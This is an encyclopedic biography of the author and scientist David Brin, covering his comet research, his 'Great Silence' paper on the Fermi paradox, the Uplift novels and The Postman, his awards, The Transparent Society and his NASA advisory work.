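# David Brin: scientist, science fiction author and commentator on AI

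## What did Brin study, and what did he contribute to science?

David Brin (born 1950) is an American author who trained as a planetary scientist. He began his career in research, with a theory of how comets behave and a long paper on why nobody has found aliens. He made his name in the 1980s with hard science fiction, in which plausible science or technology drives the plot, and later took up public speaking, consulting and advisory work for NASA. He has written about artificial intelligence since the mid-2000s, and his book on the subject, *Ailien Minds*, came out in March 2026.

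### Training

Brin earned a bachelor's degree from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1973, according to Caltech's alumni profile *David Brin, PhD*. Most of what follows comes from his own CV, *Additional biographical information for David Brin, Ph.D*. From 1973 to 1977 he was a research engineer at the Hughes Aircraft research laboratories, where he worked on semiconductors and charge-coupled devices, light-sensing chips like those astronomers later used to photograph Halley's Comet. While still at Hughes, he began a master's in electrical engineering, specialising in optics, at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). He stayed there for a doctorate under D. Asoka Mendis, which he finished in 1981. He held a postdoctoral post at the California Space Institute, also at UCSD, until 1985, and was a visiting scholar at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 1988 to 1990.

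Biographies disagree about the subjects of Brin's degrees. They give the bachelor's as astronomy or astrophysics, and the doctorate as astronomy, physics or space physics. Brin has used both "physics" and "space physics" for the doctorate, and Centauri Dreams' *SETI, METI… and Assessing Risk like Adults* (2013) has "Physics". University records do not settle the question, because Caltech's profile and the database entry for Brin's thesis, *Evolution of Cometary Nuclei as Influenced by a Dust Component* (1981), give the year but not the subject. The thesis is about gas flow and heat on a body in the solar system, so physics and space physics both describe it fairly.

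Sources also differ slightly on dates. Brin's CV gives 1977 as the end of his master's, while other accounts give 1978. The CV dates his postdoctoral post to 1982 to 1985, while others date it to 1983 to 1986. A lecturer's online summary of one of Brin's papers, *The 'Great Silence'*, favours the CV's dates for the post, because it reproduces the paper's heading with the institute's address and the date 27 September 1982.

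### How dust changes a comet

A comet's nucleus, its solid body, is a mix of ice and dust. As the comet nears the Sun, sunlight turns ice near the surface directly into gas, which streams outward and carries dust grains with it. Whether a grain leaves depends largely on its size, because the push of the gas grows roughly with the square of the grain's radius, while the grain's weight grows with the cube. The nucleus is so small that its gravity is very weak, so fine grains escape easily, but grains above a critical size are too heavy for the gas to lift. These heavy grains stay behind as the ice beneath them recedes, and in time they form a layer called the dust mantle.

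The mantle then slows the process that made it. Dust shields the ice from sunlight, so less ice turns to gas and the surface changes more slowly. In his thesis, Brin called this moderating effect "negative feedback". It can be strong. In *The Thermal History and Structure of Cometary Nuclei*, a 1991 review, Rickman described models in which a mantle about one centimetre thick almost stops the flow of gas. Such a thin layer is also fragile, and a stronger flow of gas can blow it away.

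These ideas predated Brin's work. The astronomer Fred Whipple had argued in 1950 that grains too large for the gas to carry would remain on the nucleus, and Shul'man, in *The Evolution of Cometary Nuclei*, had worked out how they could gradually screen its surface. It was still unclear why some comets are brighter before perihelion, their closest approach to the Sun, and others after it. Whipple had analysed this for more than 100 comets in his 1977 paper *Cometary Brightness Variation and Nucleus Structure*.

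Mendis and Brin (1979), in *Dust release and mantle development in comets*, published in *The Astrophysical Journal*, argued that whether a comet is brighter before or after perihelion depends on the mass ratio of dust to volatile ices in its nucleus. They assumed that the dust and ice were uniformly mixed, that the grains varied in size and that the nucleus had some gravity. If the ratio is below about two, the comet sheds its dust mantle as it approaches the Sun, passes perihelion with bare ice and is brighter afterwards. If the ratio is above two, the mantle survives perihelion and the comet is brighter on the way in.

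### The forecast for Halley's Comet

The paper included a forecast for Halley's Comet, which was due back in 1986. Assuming a dust ratio below two, Mendis and Brin predicted that the comet would suddenly lose its mantle at about 1.45 astronomical units (AU, the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun) on its way in and stay bare until it had receded to 2.035 AU. They therefore expected it to be brighter after perihelion.

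West reported in *Halley's Comet (Part I)*, a review of ground-based observations, that the comet's activity was larger and more persistent after perihelion, which fell on 9 February 1986. For a rough comparison, Halley was almost the same distance from the Sun on 10 January (0.87 AU) as on 14 March (0.90 AU), but RocketSTEM's *Comet of the Week* (2020) puts it at 5th magnitude in early January and close to 3rd throughout March. Lower magnitudes are brighter, so Halley was roughly six times as bright in March, although some of the difference came from its changing distance from Earth.

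This is a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because Halley had shown the same asymmetry in 1910 and the model only had to reproduce it. The two distances in the forecast were a harder test. Halley crossed 1.45 AU in early December 1985. West's chronology records two gas tails around that date but no sudden brightening, though it lists only highlights and could have omitted one. As the comet moved away from the Sun, it was still releasing some dust at 8.6 AU in the spring of 1988, so any mantle that had grown back had not sealed it.

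The pictures from Giotto, the European Space Agency probe that passed within 600 km of the nucleus on 14 March 1986, were harder to reconcile with the model. According to Mendis and Brin, the surface should have been bare ice at that point, but Kührt and Keller (1996) pointed out in *On the Importance of Dust in Cometary Nuclei* that only about 20% of the sunlit surface was active.

The presumed ratio also looks doubtful. Rickman's review puts Halley's dust-to-ice ratio near two, much higher than most astronomers had believed before the encounters, and Kührt and Keller argued that measurements of the dust around a comet tend to underestimate how much the nucleus contains. If the true ratio is above two, the 1979 model wrongly makes Halley brighter before perihelion. So although the forecast correctly had Halley brighter after perihelion, the reasoning behind it was quite possibly wrong.

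### Three models of a dust layer

Brin's thesis went further into what the dust layer itself is like, and he published the core of it in 1980 as "Three models of dust layers on cometary nuclei". (He returned to the subject in fiction with *Heart of the Comet*, a 1986 novel written with Gregory Benford.)

In the first model, the *loose lattice*, grains lie on the surface and stay or escape depending on the balance between gas pushing up and gravity pulling down. The outcome depends on the original mix of dust and ice. The second model, the *heavy mantle*, describes a thicker layer in which gas speed varies with depth. Brin used it to predict how many grains of each size escape into the tail, and then accounted for the shadow this dust casts on the nucleus. He applied both models to a common type of cometary outburst and to the slow changes astronomers see in comets over many returns to the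 Sun.

The third model is based on what engineers call a *fluidized bed*, in which gas blows up through sand fast enough to make the grains churn like a boiling liquid without leaving the bed. Brin proposed that a comet's dust does something similar at some stages of the comet's life, particularly near perihelion. He used heuristic arguments to check that the idea was compatible with observation. He also worked out that some lifted grains would fall back and settle elsewhere on the nucleus.

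Kührt and Keller named Brin's 1980 paper among the models that cannot explain why large areas of a comet stay inactive. They attributed the inactivity to dust grains sticking together. This cohesion is the strongest of the three forces on the dust, and a model that compares only gas pressure with gravity omits it. They estimated that the pressure of the escaping gas never exceeds about 100 pascals, which is still more than the weight of the dust layer, so a loose mantle blows off. Clumped dust has a cohesive strength of 100 to 100,000 pascals, so a crust whose grains bond to one another and to the interior can stay in place for many orbits.

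On the web page for *Ailien Minds*, Brin writes that every science programme that depicts a comet now portrays "the model developed in Brin's PhD research". That claim is too strong, even as a loose description. The general idea of ice under a dusty skin is Whipple's, and the thesis models have trouble with the familiar image of jets bursting from a few spots on the nucleus, which matches what Giotto photographed. *The friable sponge model of a cometary nucleus* (Horanyi, Gombosi and colleagues, 1984), which built on the work soon afterwards, gives fairer credit. It describes the mantle model as first suggested by Whipple and then developed by Mendis and Brin. That is a respectable contribution for a doctoral student, and scientists have continued to study the question behind it. SpaceRef, for example, has reported on a later proposal that landslides keep comets active by exposing fresh ice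 under the insulating dust.

### The Great Silence

By the time he finished his thesis, Brin had already turned to the larger question of why there is no evidence of extraterrestrial civilisations, a puzzle better known as the Fermi paradox. Others had raised it before him. Brin (1983) called this absence of evidence "the Great Silence" in a 27-page article of that name in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*. If starships can travel at even a tenth of the speed of light, and each colony eventually founds more colonies, settlers should spread throughout the Galaxy. In *Xenology*, a popular article on the same subject, Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that this would happen within sixty million years, a small part of the Galaxy's history.

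The usual starting point was the Drake equation, which estimates the number of places where a technological civilisation has arisen and still exists:

E = R × fg × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the rate at which stars form, fg is the fraction of those stars that are stable and have planets, and ne is the number of suitable planets around each. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets where life appears, the fraction of living worlds that produce intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is how long such a civilisation lasts.

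Brin objected that this counts only the places where species originate. An astronomer looking at the sky would also notice their colonies, and would miss any species that was hiding. He therefore added three factors: the speed at which a species expands (v), how long each colony survives (L′), and how likely humans are to notice the species (A). If colonies endure, the number of settled systems grows with the cube of the distance the species has spread, but if they die out quickly, only the outermost shell is alive and the number grows with the square. Once the expansion outgrows the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, the number in that shell grows only in proportion to the distance.

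With the longer equation, Brin could file almost every proposed solution under the factor it makes small.

| Factor | Explanation that makes it small | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| fl (life appears) | The step from organic chemistry to self-copying molecules is very rare | Life arose on Earth within 700 to 900 million years of the planet's formation |
| fi (intelligence evolves) | Human intelligence is a fluke | Apes and dolphins reached similar abilities separately |
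| L (civilisation lasts) | War, exhausted resources or hostile machines end it | The cause has to catch almost every species |
| v (speed of expansion) | Travel is too slow, or old species lose interest | A few exceptions would still fill the Galaxy |
| A (visibility) | Aliens keep Earth as a zoo or in quarantine, or humans listen in the wrong way | Zoo theories are nearly impossible to test |
| L′ (colony survives) | Settlers ruin each world and die out | They should have left traces, perhaps among the asteroids |

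The difficulties in the middle rows come from a principle Brin called non-exclusivity, which holds that species will differ unless something forces them to be alike. If 99% of civilisations stayed at home, the other 1% would still spread, and an observer would see them. So an explanation fails if it relies on all aliens having the same taste or temperament.

In a passage reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin named "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust" as the only ideas wholly consistent with observation and non-exclusivity. In the second, waves of colonists strip the worlds they settle and then collapse, leaving a Galaxy of recovering wastelands. Brin wondered whether the extinction of the dinosaurs was one such episode, though in *Xenology* he called the evidence tenuous and put the idea near the bottom of his list.

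The first candidate explanation involves machines. Brin writes in the 1983 abstract that space-faring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the Galaxy, meaning robot probes that copy themselves at each star and send the copies onward. Such probes make the Galaxy's silence harder to explain, since they need no food and can travel for as long as a journey takes, but they could also be the cause of it. If one species in ten thousand were paranoid enough to build probes that home in on new radio signals and destroy the source, that species alone could keep the Galaxy quiet. The explanation's logical strength is that it doesn't require aliens to agree with one another. However, no direct evidence supports it, and Brin later narrowed it. He reasoned that Earth's oxygen has revealed the presence of life for more than a billion years, so probes that destroy all life are very unlikely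 to exist. That objection doesn't apply to probes that attack only after detecting radio signals.

The paper remains valuable for its catalogue of explanations and for the name it gave the puzzle. Other researchers have used the term, as in Annis (1999), *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. The puzzle also inspired Brin's short story "The Crystal Spheres". Brin has continued to add to the list of explanations. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he suggested in a 2014 essay that feudalism and other rigid hierarchies held back science for most of human history and may be doing the same on other planets.

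### Whether to send messages

If the silence might have a dangerous cause, it matters whether humanity keeps quiet. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) had mostly meant listening, but some radio astronomers also wanted to send messages, a practice known as messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev sent several from a large dish at Evpatoria in Crimea.

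Brin objected to transmitting unprompted signals without international consultation, and he gives his side of the dispute in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. In the 1980s and early 1990s he sat on a committee that drafted two voluntary protocols. One asked anyone who detected a signal to consult internationally before replying, and the other asked the same of anyone who planned to transmit unprompted. When later meetings dropped the second request, Brin resigned from SETI-related bodies in protest, as did John Billingham, who had run NASA's SETI programme, and the former diplomat Michael Michaud. Brin says he does not want a permanent ban on transmissions. His model is the Asilomar process, in which geneticists met to discuss the dangers of their own research and agreed on precautions.

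Brin reports several replies from those who favour transmitting. One is that aliens could already know about us, because Earth has leaked radio and television signals for decades. Brin counters with a calculation by Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, whom he saw as a defender of those transmitting. Shostak found that even the heavy leakage of the 1980s would fade into the background not very far into space, unless someone aimed an enormous antenna straight at Earth. Brin adds that if aliens already know about us, there is little point in transmitting. A second reply is that nobody can do harm across interstellar distances. Brin thinks an attack is unlikely but possible, since a simple antimatter rocket travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could wreck a planet. Zaitsev argued, more unusually, that silent civilisations are timid and that a braver newcomer should coax them into speaking.

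Shostak's objection to the consultations themselves is the most serious. He argued that if the worst case is the end of humanity, no level of risk is acceptable, so the talks can only end in a permanent ban. Asilomar is an imperfect answer, because geneticists could measure in the laboratory how dangerous their organisms were, but no experiment can measure the intentions of aliens nobody has found. Brin's better answer is practical. He expected that within a decade or two private owners would have transmitters powerful enough to reach other stars, so no ban could last, and the discussion should take place before then.

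## Which novels made Brin's name, and what did they win?

Brin's first novel, *Sundiver*, came out in 1980, while he was finishing his doctorate on comets. It is a detective story about an expedition into the Sun, where the crew find living creatures and uncover a plot against a powerful alien species. It took third place among first novels in the annual readers' poll of *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine. Brin wrote five more novels set in the same universe, and the first two made him famous.

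### How uplift works

In the Uplift novels, almost no species becomes intelligent through evolution alone. An older species chooses a promising animal and alters its genes until it can talk, reason and travel in space. Brin calls this *uplift*. The older species becomes the patron and the younger one its client, and the client typically owes its patron 100,000 years of service. Patrons gain status from the species they raise and often form powerful clans with them. The chain of patrons goes back more than two billion years to the Progenitors, a vanished first species. Many of the other species have religious doctrines about what happened to the Progenitors.

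This civilisation, the Five Galaxies, has institutes that enforce its rules. The Migration Institute decides who may settle which planets, and keeps some empty for ages so that they can recover and new animals can evolve. The Library Institute keeps the knowledge of billions of years. Most species assume that everything useful is already in the Library, so they look things up and seldom invent. They have never developed calculus, and solve every problem by brute-force computation. Humans use the Library as little as they can and build their own, mostly inferior, ships, which occasionally lets them surprise stronger enemies. They also have reason to distrust the Library Institute, which, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brin, David*, is supposed to be autonomous but has become corrupt.

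Humans fit badly into this order because they have no known patron. Most of them believe they evolved unaided, which other species regard as heresy. The rival theory is that a patron began to raise them and then criminally abandoned them. An older species would normally have forced such orphans to become its clients, or destroyed them for the damage to their planet. Humans escape this because they had raised chimpanzees and dolphins before they met any aliens, which makes them patrons themselves.

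Brin coined the term "uplift", but the idea is older. In H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist surgically turns animals into tormented near-humans. In Lightspeed's interview *David Brin*, from about 2012, Brin contrasted his version with earlier ones in which the animals end up as slaves, and said he wanted "additional voices for our culture". He admitted that his novels portray the end of the process, 200 years ahead, and that reaching it would take years of mistakes and pain. Most of the ethical difficulty lies in those years, which the books largely pass over. They do show some of the harm, since their dolphins are still an unfinished experiment and some of the newer genetic mixes become dangerous under stress.

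### The dolphins' ship and the chimpanzees' war

*Startide Rising* (1983) follows the *Streaker*, a starship with a dolphin crew and a few humans aboard. The crew finds a huge derelict fleet and an ancient corpse, which may be relics of the Progenitors. News of the find spreads, and alien fleets chase the ship to Kithrup, a remote ocean world, where it hides underwater while its pursuers fight overhead. Glenn (2018) recounts in *Best 1983 Adventures (10)* that some of the dolphins then begin to revert to an animal state, and there is a mutiny. Brin gives the dolphins three languages: a form of English, a whistled verse resembling haiku, and the dreamlike song of their wild ancestors. The language a dolphin uses often shows how well it is coping.

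The Publishers Weekly reviewer of a revised edition of *Startide Rising* was most impressed by its political, cultural and linguistic background. The reviewer also picked out the ethical problem at the centre of the series, that a patron may raise a species only to indenture it.

*The Uplift War* (1987) takes place at about the same time on Garth, a colony with a large population of uplifted chimpanzees. Birdlike aliens called the Gubru invade it during the conflict set off by the *Streaker*'s discovery, and the chimpanzees carry on much of the resistance. Some humans have been secretly uplifting gorillas there, despite an agreement to wait. At a formal ceremony the gorillas choose their own patrons, though patrons normally choose their clients. They pick the Thennanin, a military power hostile to Earth, and the choice turns the Thennanin into allies.

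Garth's past resembles that of the ruined colony worlds in Brin's paper on the Great Silence. Fifty thousand years earlier, another badly uplifted species had reverted to an animal state and hunted most of the planet's large animals to extinction. But the galaxy in the novels is crowded and has an institute meant to prevent that kind of ruin.

Brin returned to the series with *Brightness Reef* (1995), *Infinity's Shore* (1996) and *Heaven's Reach* (1998), which tell one continuous story. Most of it takes place on Jijo, a planet that the Migration Institute has closed to settlement for a million years. Fugitives from several species live there illegally, in a geologically active region where the moving crust will eventually bury every trace of them. Many of them hope to lose their intelligence and become innocent animals again, the opposite of uplift. The *Streaker* then arrives, followed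 by its pursuers. The later volumes also feature kinds of life that the earlier books had only mentioned, including machine life and hydrogen-breathing beings.

### Are the Uplift books hard science fiction?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction ranks Brin as the most popular hard science fiction author to appear in the 1980s and the second most important, after Greg Bear. It calls *Startide Rising* one of the most rousing space operas (adventures on a galactic scale) yet written. But it also says that the limits of physics are "flouted with high-handed panache" in Brin's stories, whereas Bear tries to keep to scientific discipline.

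The charge is fair, since no known physics would let ships cross between galaxies within a crew's lifetime. Brin's scientific care goes mostly into other subjects, such as ecology, language and the way a new species might slip back under stress. The critic doesn't count the loose physics as a failure, and finds the books as compulsive as anything in the genre. A sharper point in the entry is that humans have a flattering role, proving more ambitious and energetic than the older species, much as in American science fiction of the mid-twentieth century. That role fits a little awkwardly with the series' case for giving other species a voice.

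### "The Crystal Spheres"

Brin's best-known short story, published in *Analog* in January 1984, deals with the Great Silence. Humanity's first starship smashes into an invisible shell around the solar system. Later crews learn that every star with a habitable planet has such a shell, that it blocks radio as well as ships, and that only the inhabitants can break it, from the inside. Explorers cannot settle any living world until its own people have broken their shell. When they finally find a broken shell, the species that lived there has gone to wait near a black hole for others to emerge.

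The shells are a purely invented explanation for the silence, but they pass Brin's own test of non-exclusivity because they stop every species, whatever its temperament.

### The Postman

Brin's most famous book outside the series is *The Postman* (1985), which has no aliens. He expanded it from two novellas published in *Asimov's* magazine, "The Postman" (November 1982) and "Cyclops" (March 1984). In his 1998 essay *The Postman: the Movie*, Brin explains that he wrote the novel as an answer to books and films that "seem to revel in the idea of civilization's fall". John Hay's article *The American Mad Max* (2017) likewise treats it as an alternative to the lone-wolf heroes of the *Mad Max* films.

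The hero, Gordon Krantz, is a former drama student who wanders through Oregon years after a war and plagues have destroyed the United States, performing scraps of Shakespeare for food. After bandits rob him, he shelters in an abandoned postal van and puts on the dead postman's uniform to keep warm. When he reaches a village, people want so badly to believe in him that he claims to represent a "Restored United States" and carries their letters to the next village. His lie begins to come true as the letters arrive and neighbours who had been strangers start to think of themselves as one country again.

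In the second part, Gordon finds a town that takes orders from Cyclops, supposedly an intelligent computer that survived the war. A mob wrecked the machine long ago, and a group of scientists speak for it to keep order and learning alive, collecting food in return for its advice. Gordon's invented postal service also gives people hope, but unlike Cyclops, it becomes real once enough people carry mail.

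The third part is a war against the Holnists, survivalist militias who follow the writings of Nathan Holn, an advocate of rule by violent men. The country could have recovered from its disasters, but the Holnists attacked aid workers and towns until it collapsed. They too act on a story that someone wrote, so in the novel a shared belief can wreck a society as well as rebuild one, depending on how it leads people to treat each other.

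The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reviews the novel coolly, complaining that it praises "Yankee decencies" without examining the culture that produced them, and that it slides into an unconvincing comic-book fight between heroes and supervillains. The second complaint is more damaging because the first two parts make recovery depend on ordinary people who answer letters and keep promises, but the climax relies on enhanced super-soldiers.

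### Kevin Costner's film

Brin sold the film rights to *The Postman* within months of publication. By his account, the first screenwriter, Eric Roth, discarded the story and reversed its moral, and the project stalled for about a decade. Kevin Costner then took it on as director and star and hired Brian Helgeland, who suggested borrowing from the novel. They used mainly its first third, dropped Cyclops, and did not consult Brin.

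Warner Bros. released *The Postman* on Christmas Day 1997. It ran for almost three hours, cost about $80 million and earned about $30 million worldwide. Reviewers panned it, and it won Worst Picture and four other Golden Raspberry Awards, the mock prizes for the year's worst films. Helgeland shared the screenplay award the day before he won an Oscar for *L.A. Confidential*.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Postman, The* describes the film as good-hearted but absurd, because it confuses hope with wish-fulfilment. Its hero becomes a kind of messiah who settles the war by beating the enemy general in single combat. This weakens what the critic sees as Brin's warning about how easily a small group of white supremacists could subvert a government. The critic finds the case for a community-spirited society "somewhat more developed" in the novel.

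Brin was kinder to the film, saying he was "not ashamed to be associated with" it. He compared watching it to having a big golden retriever jump into your lap and lick your face. He thought Costner had rescued the soul of the main character, a liar who slowly learns his own worth. He also praised the music and photography, but he found some scenes bloated and self-indulgent and would have written the final battle differently.

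Brin explained the film's failure by pointing to his prediction, made before the reviews, that the right would resent the attack on militias, the left would dislike the flag, and cynics would sneer at the idealism. Some critics did object to the sentiment, but this explanation understates the film's own problems. Two test screenings had already gone very badly, and Costner refused the studio's requests to shorten it. Brin's habit of judging films by their message may have influenced his explanation. In *Alvaro Zinos-Amaro Reviews Vivid Tomorrows*, a review of the later book that includes the essay, Zinos-Amaro (2021) admires Brin's moral seriousness but finds it reductive because it tends to miss what makes cinema different from other arts.

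### The awards

Brin won most of his major prizes between 1984 and 1988. In 1984, *Startide Rising* won both the Hugo and the Nebula, the two main awards in English-language science fiction. SFWA's *1983 Nebula Awards* lists it ahead of novels by Gene Wolfe and Jack Vance, and The Hugo Awards' *1984 Hugo Awards* lists it ahead of Isaac Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*. Professional writers vote for the Nebula, and members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugo. Brin's CV shows that he was secretary of SFWA, the writers' association, from 1982 to 1984. That could have helped with the Nebula, but the Hugo voters were a separate and much broader group.

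The next year, "The Crystal Spheres" won the Hugo for short story and "Cyclops" lost in the novella category (The Hugo Awards, *1985 Hugo Awards*). *The Postman* lost to Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* for both the Hugo (The Hugo Awards, *1986 Hugo Awards*) and the Nebula (SFWA, *1985 Nebula Awards*), but *Locus* readers preferred Brin's book (Science Fiction Awards Database, *Locus Awards 1986*).

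It also won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. Academic critics and writers choose the winning novel, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *John W Campbell Memorial Award*. Science Fiction Awards Database's *John W Campbell Memorial Award 1986* lists Kingsley Amis among the judges and Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* in second place. *The Uplift War* won Brin a second Hugo for best novel, as The Hugo Awards' *1988 Hugo Awards* shows.

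| Work | Award | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Startide Rising* | Hugo, novel | 1984 | Won |
| *Startide Rising* | Nebula, novel | 1983 (presented 1984) | Won |
| *Startide Rising* | Locus, science fiction novel | 1984 | Won |
| "The Crystal Spheres" | Hugo, short story | 1985 | Won |
| *The Postman* | Campbell Memorial | 1986 | Won |
| *The Postman* | Locus, science fiction novel | 1986 | Won |
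| *The Postman* | Hugo, novel | 1986 | Nominated |
| *The Postman* | Nebula, novel | 1985 (presented 1986) | Nominated |
| *The Uplift War* | Hugo, novel | 1988 | Won |
| *The Uplift War* | Locus, science fiction novel | 1988 | Won |
| *The Uplift War* | Nebula, novel | 1987 (presented 1988) | Nominated |

Brin has won three Hugos from twelve nominations and one Nebula from three, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *David Brin*. His own list in *Additional biographical information for David Brin, Ph.D* gives the right years for all four wins but misdates some nominations. For instance, it includes a Hugo novella nomination in 1984, but the official ballot for that year has none for him. The novella version of "The Postman" was on the 1983 ballot.

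### Other novels, and a slower pace

*Heart of the Comet* (1986), which Brin wrote with the physicist Gregory Benford, is about a mission to live inside Halley's Comet. It came second in the *Locus* poll. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the partnership "occasionally uneasy" and contrasts Benford's cosmic longing with Brin's determined cheerfulness.

*Earth* (1990), later known for its forecasts, is set in 2038, when scientists have lost an artificial black hole inside the planet and have to stop it from eating its way out. The novel has a large cast and covers most of the environmental problems of the day. It earned a Hugo nomination and another second place in the *Locus* poll. The Encyclopedia's critic respects its ambition but objects that the last-minute, pulp-style rescue clashes with the serious subject. This is much the same complaint as the one about *The Postman*, and it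 is fair. Brin repeatedly sets up a problem that a whole society has to solve, then ends with a spectacular fight or escape.

*Kiln People* (2002) is a detective story in which people make clay copies of themselves that last about a day. A copy runs errands or takes risks for its owner, who can then absorb its memories. The book was a finalist for the Hugo, Locus, Campbell Memorial and Arthur C. Clarke awards, and lost each to a different novel.

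After that, Brin's novels came more slowly. He had published twelve between 1980 and 1999, counting *Foundation's Triumph*, his contribution to Asimov's series, but ten years separate *Kiln People* from *Existence* (2012). In Lightspeed, Brin attributed the gap to the complexity of *Existence* and to work on a comedy and a series for teenagers, both of which later appeared. He also promised to write about how the *Streaker*'s dolphins get home. In October 2025, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction still listed only six Uplift novels, the last from 1998.

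## How did a novelist become a government adviser and public commentator?

Brin's CV dates his work as a speaker and consultant from 1990, the year his novel *Earth* came out. His nonfiction book *The Transparent Society* (1998), which examines what happens to freedom when cameras and databases are everywhere, made him a voice on technology policy. Brin had been trying out the argument for a couple of years before it came out, and in 1997 Metroactive, a Silicon Valley news site, reported his hope for "openness, trust and mutual accountability" in place of lost privacy.

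### The argument of *The Transparent Society*

The opening chapter, Brin's *The Challenge of an Open Society*, compares two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer who arrests a shoplifter in this second city is careful about the suspect's rights, because strangers could be watching. Brin admits he would find either city hard to get used to, but he thinks people will have to choose between them.

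Brin starts by claiming that surveillance will spread whatever the law says. Britain already had more than 300,000 public cameras, and the price of a disguised camera in the United States had dropped from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. He also repeats reports of large drops in crime, such as a fall to one seventieth of the former level in parts of King's Lynn, an English town. The criminologists Brandon Welsh and David Farrington later reviewed the research and found only modest reductions, mostly in car parks. But cameras were cheap and popular, which is all Brin's claim requires.

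He then argues that a ban would leave the cameras with the powerful. Devices keep getting smaller and harder to find, and the rich, the police and the technically skilled will have them "whether legally or surreptitiously". In the first city, some residents believe official statements that the cameras are gone. Brin concludes that because nobody can get rid of the cameras, citizens should have the same right as the authorities to look through them, and should use it to watch the authorities.

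If the police can evade a ban on cameras, they can presumably also evade a rule that opens their control room. Brin relies on culture to prevent this: an eager press, plenty of lawyers, and a public raised on films that encourage distrust of authority. That may work in a country that already has those things. But he notes that the new nations of Latin America copied the checks and balances of the United States constitution, and none stayed consistently free.

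Brin doesn't want to abolish privacy. Homes are off limits in his second city, and he argues that people protect their privacy better when they can see who is spying on them. His example is a restaurant, where diners rarely stare because others would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and watch unnoticed.

### Reciprocal accountability

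The book rests on a wider principle, *reciprocal accountability*, in which rivals and citizens expose one another's faults so that no power goes unchecked. Brin reasons that criticism is the only known cure for serious error, but that leaders hate to hear it. People are bad at finding their own mistakes, and their competitors are eager to point them out.

Brin's main examples are science, markets and democracy. Scientists accept a theory only after others have tried hard to disprove it. Companies that make too many mistakes lose customers and investors, and politicians face opponents and reporters who want to uncover their failures. He later added sport and courts, where each side attacks the other's evidence. In all five, rules make conflict useful. A market without rules rewards fraud, and a match without a referee can become a brawl. In 2000 he published a law journal article on how society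 could use conflict in the same way for other disputes. The *biography of DAVID BRIN, Ph.D* on his website lists it as "Disputation Arenas".

Brin says less about who enforces the rules once one competitor is strong enough to change them. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a similar problem about transparency in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (Schneier, 2008), arguing that equal visibility doesn't help people whose power is unequal. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list, but you can do very little with the officer's name. Schneier compared existing power to an exponent, because people with more of it gain more from each new piece of information. He therefore wanted openness for government, which narrows the gap in power, but not openness for ordinary people, which widens it.

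Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argued that free societies have been dealing with this problem for two centuries by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against management. People who are weak alone can join campaigning organisations and pool what he called their "Schneier exponent". He added that secrecy also helps the powerful, and that if openness applies only to elites, somebody has to define who the elites are, which he expected the elites to do themselves.

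Brin was wrong to write in the reply that judges throw out the arrests of people who record the police "every time". In 2001 the highest court in Massachusetts had upheld the conviction of a motorist who secretly taped a traffic stop. His better evidence was a case from Schneier's own essay. Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect, had secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

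Brin and Schneier both approve of cameras pointed at the police. They disagree about cameras pointed at everyone else, and Schneier has the stronger case on that point. An organisation can fight a bad policy, but it cannot do much for one person during a traffic stop, and an agency with databases will always get more out of the same footage than a passer-by can.

### Which award did the book win?

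*The Transparent Society* won the Eli M. Oboler Memorial Award in 2000, according to the American Library Association's *Eli M. Oboler Memorial Award Recipients*. The award is for published work on intellectual freedom. Brin's website variously calls it the "Freedom of Speech Award", the "Freedom of Speech Prize" and the "Obeler Freedom of Speech Award". The association repeats a common misreading of the book when it summarises it as saying that the best way to preserve freedom "will be to give up our privacy". Brin's CV also lists the McGannon Communication Policy Research Award for the book.

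### Advising NASA

Brin's best-documented government post is on the External Council of NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts (NIAC), a programme that funds early study of speculative space technology. Turner, Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts (NIAC) Program*. A first award of up to $175,000 pays for a nine-month feasibility study. A second, of up to $600,000, develops the best ideas for up to two years. A rare third award, of up to $2 million, helps transfer an idea to another NASA programme, another agency or a company. Every study has to show what its idea would do for a specific mission. The programme funded 329 studies between 2011 and May 2025. A 2014 batch included a submarine for Saturn's moon Titan and a "comet hitchhiker", according to Waldman (2014) in *I'm helping NASA turn science fiction into science*.

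The council assesses how well the programme is meeting its goals. Members attend the orientation meeting for new projects and the public symposium, then meet to discuss what they have seen and give feedback. They make no formal recommendations, cannot apply for funding and do not help choose the winners.

*Additional biographical information for David Brin, Ph.D* gives both 2010 and 2011 as his starting date. Either year is possible because NASA restarted the programme in late 2010 and 2011, after closing an earlier version in 2007. Waldman, who joined the council in July 2014 and later chaired it, named Brin as a fellow member.

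He probably still has the role in 2026. His website and The Planetary Society's *Advisory Council*, a page on the space advocacy group's own advisers, both list it as current. NASA's undated profile of Brin confirms that he has served on the programme's council. The programme is still running. In July 2026 it announced 18 new awards worth $3.2 million, according to JPL's *NASA Awards 2026 Innovative Technology Concepts* (2026).

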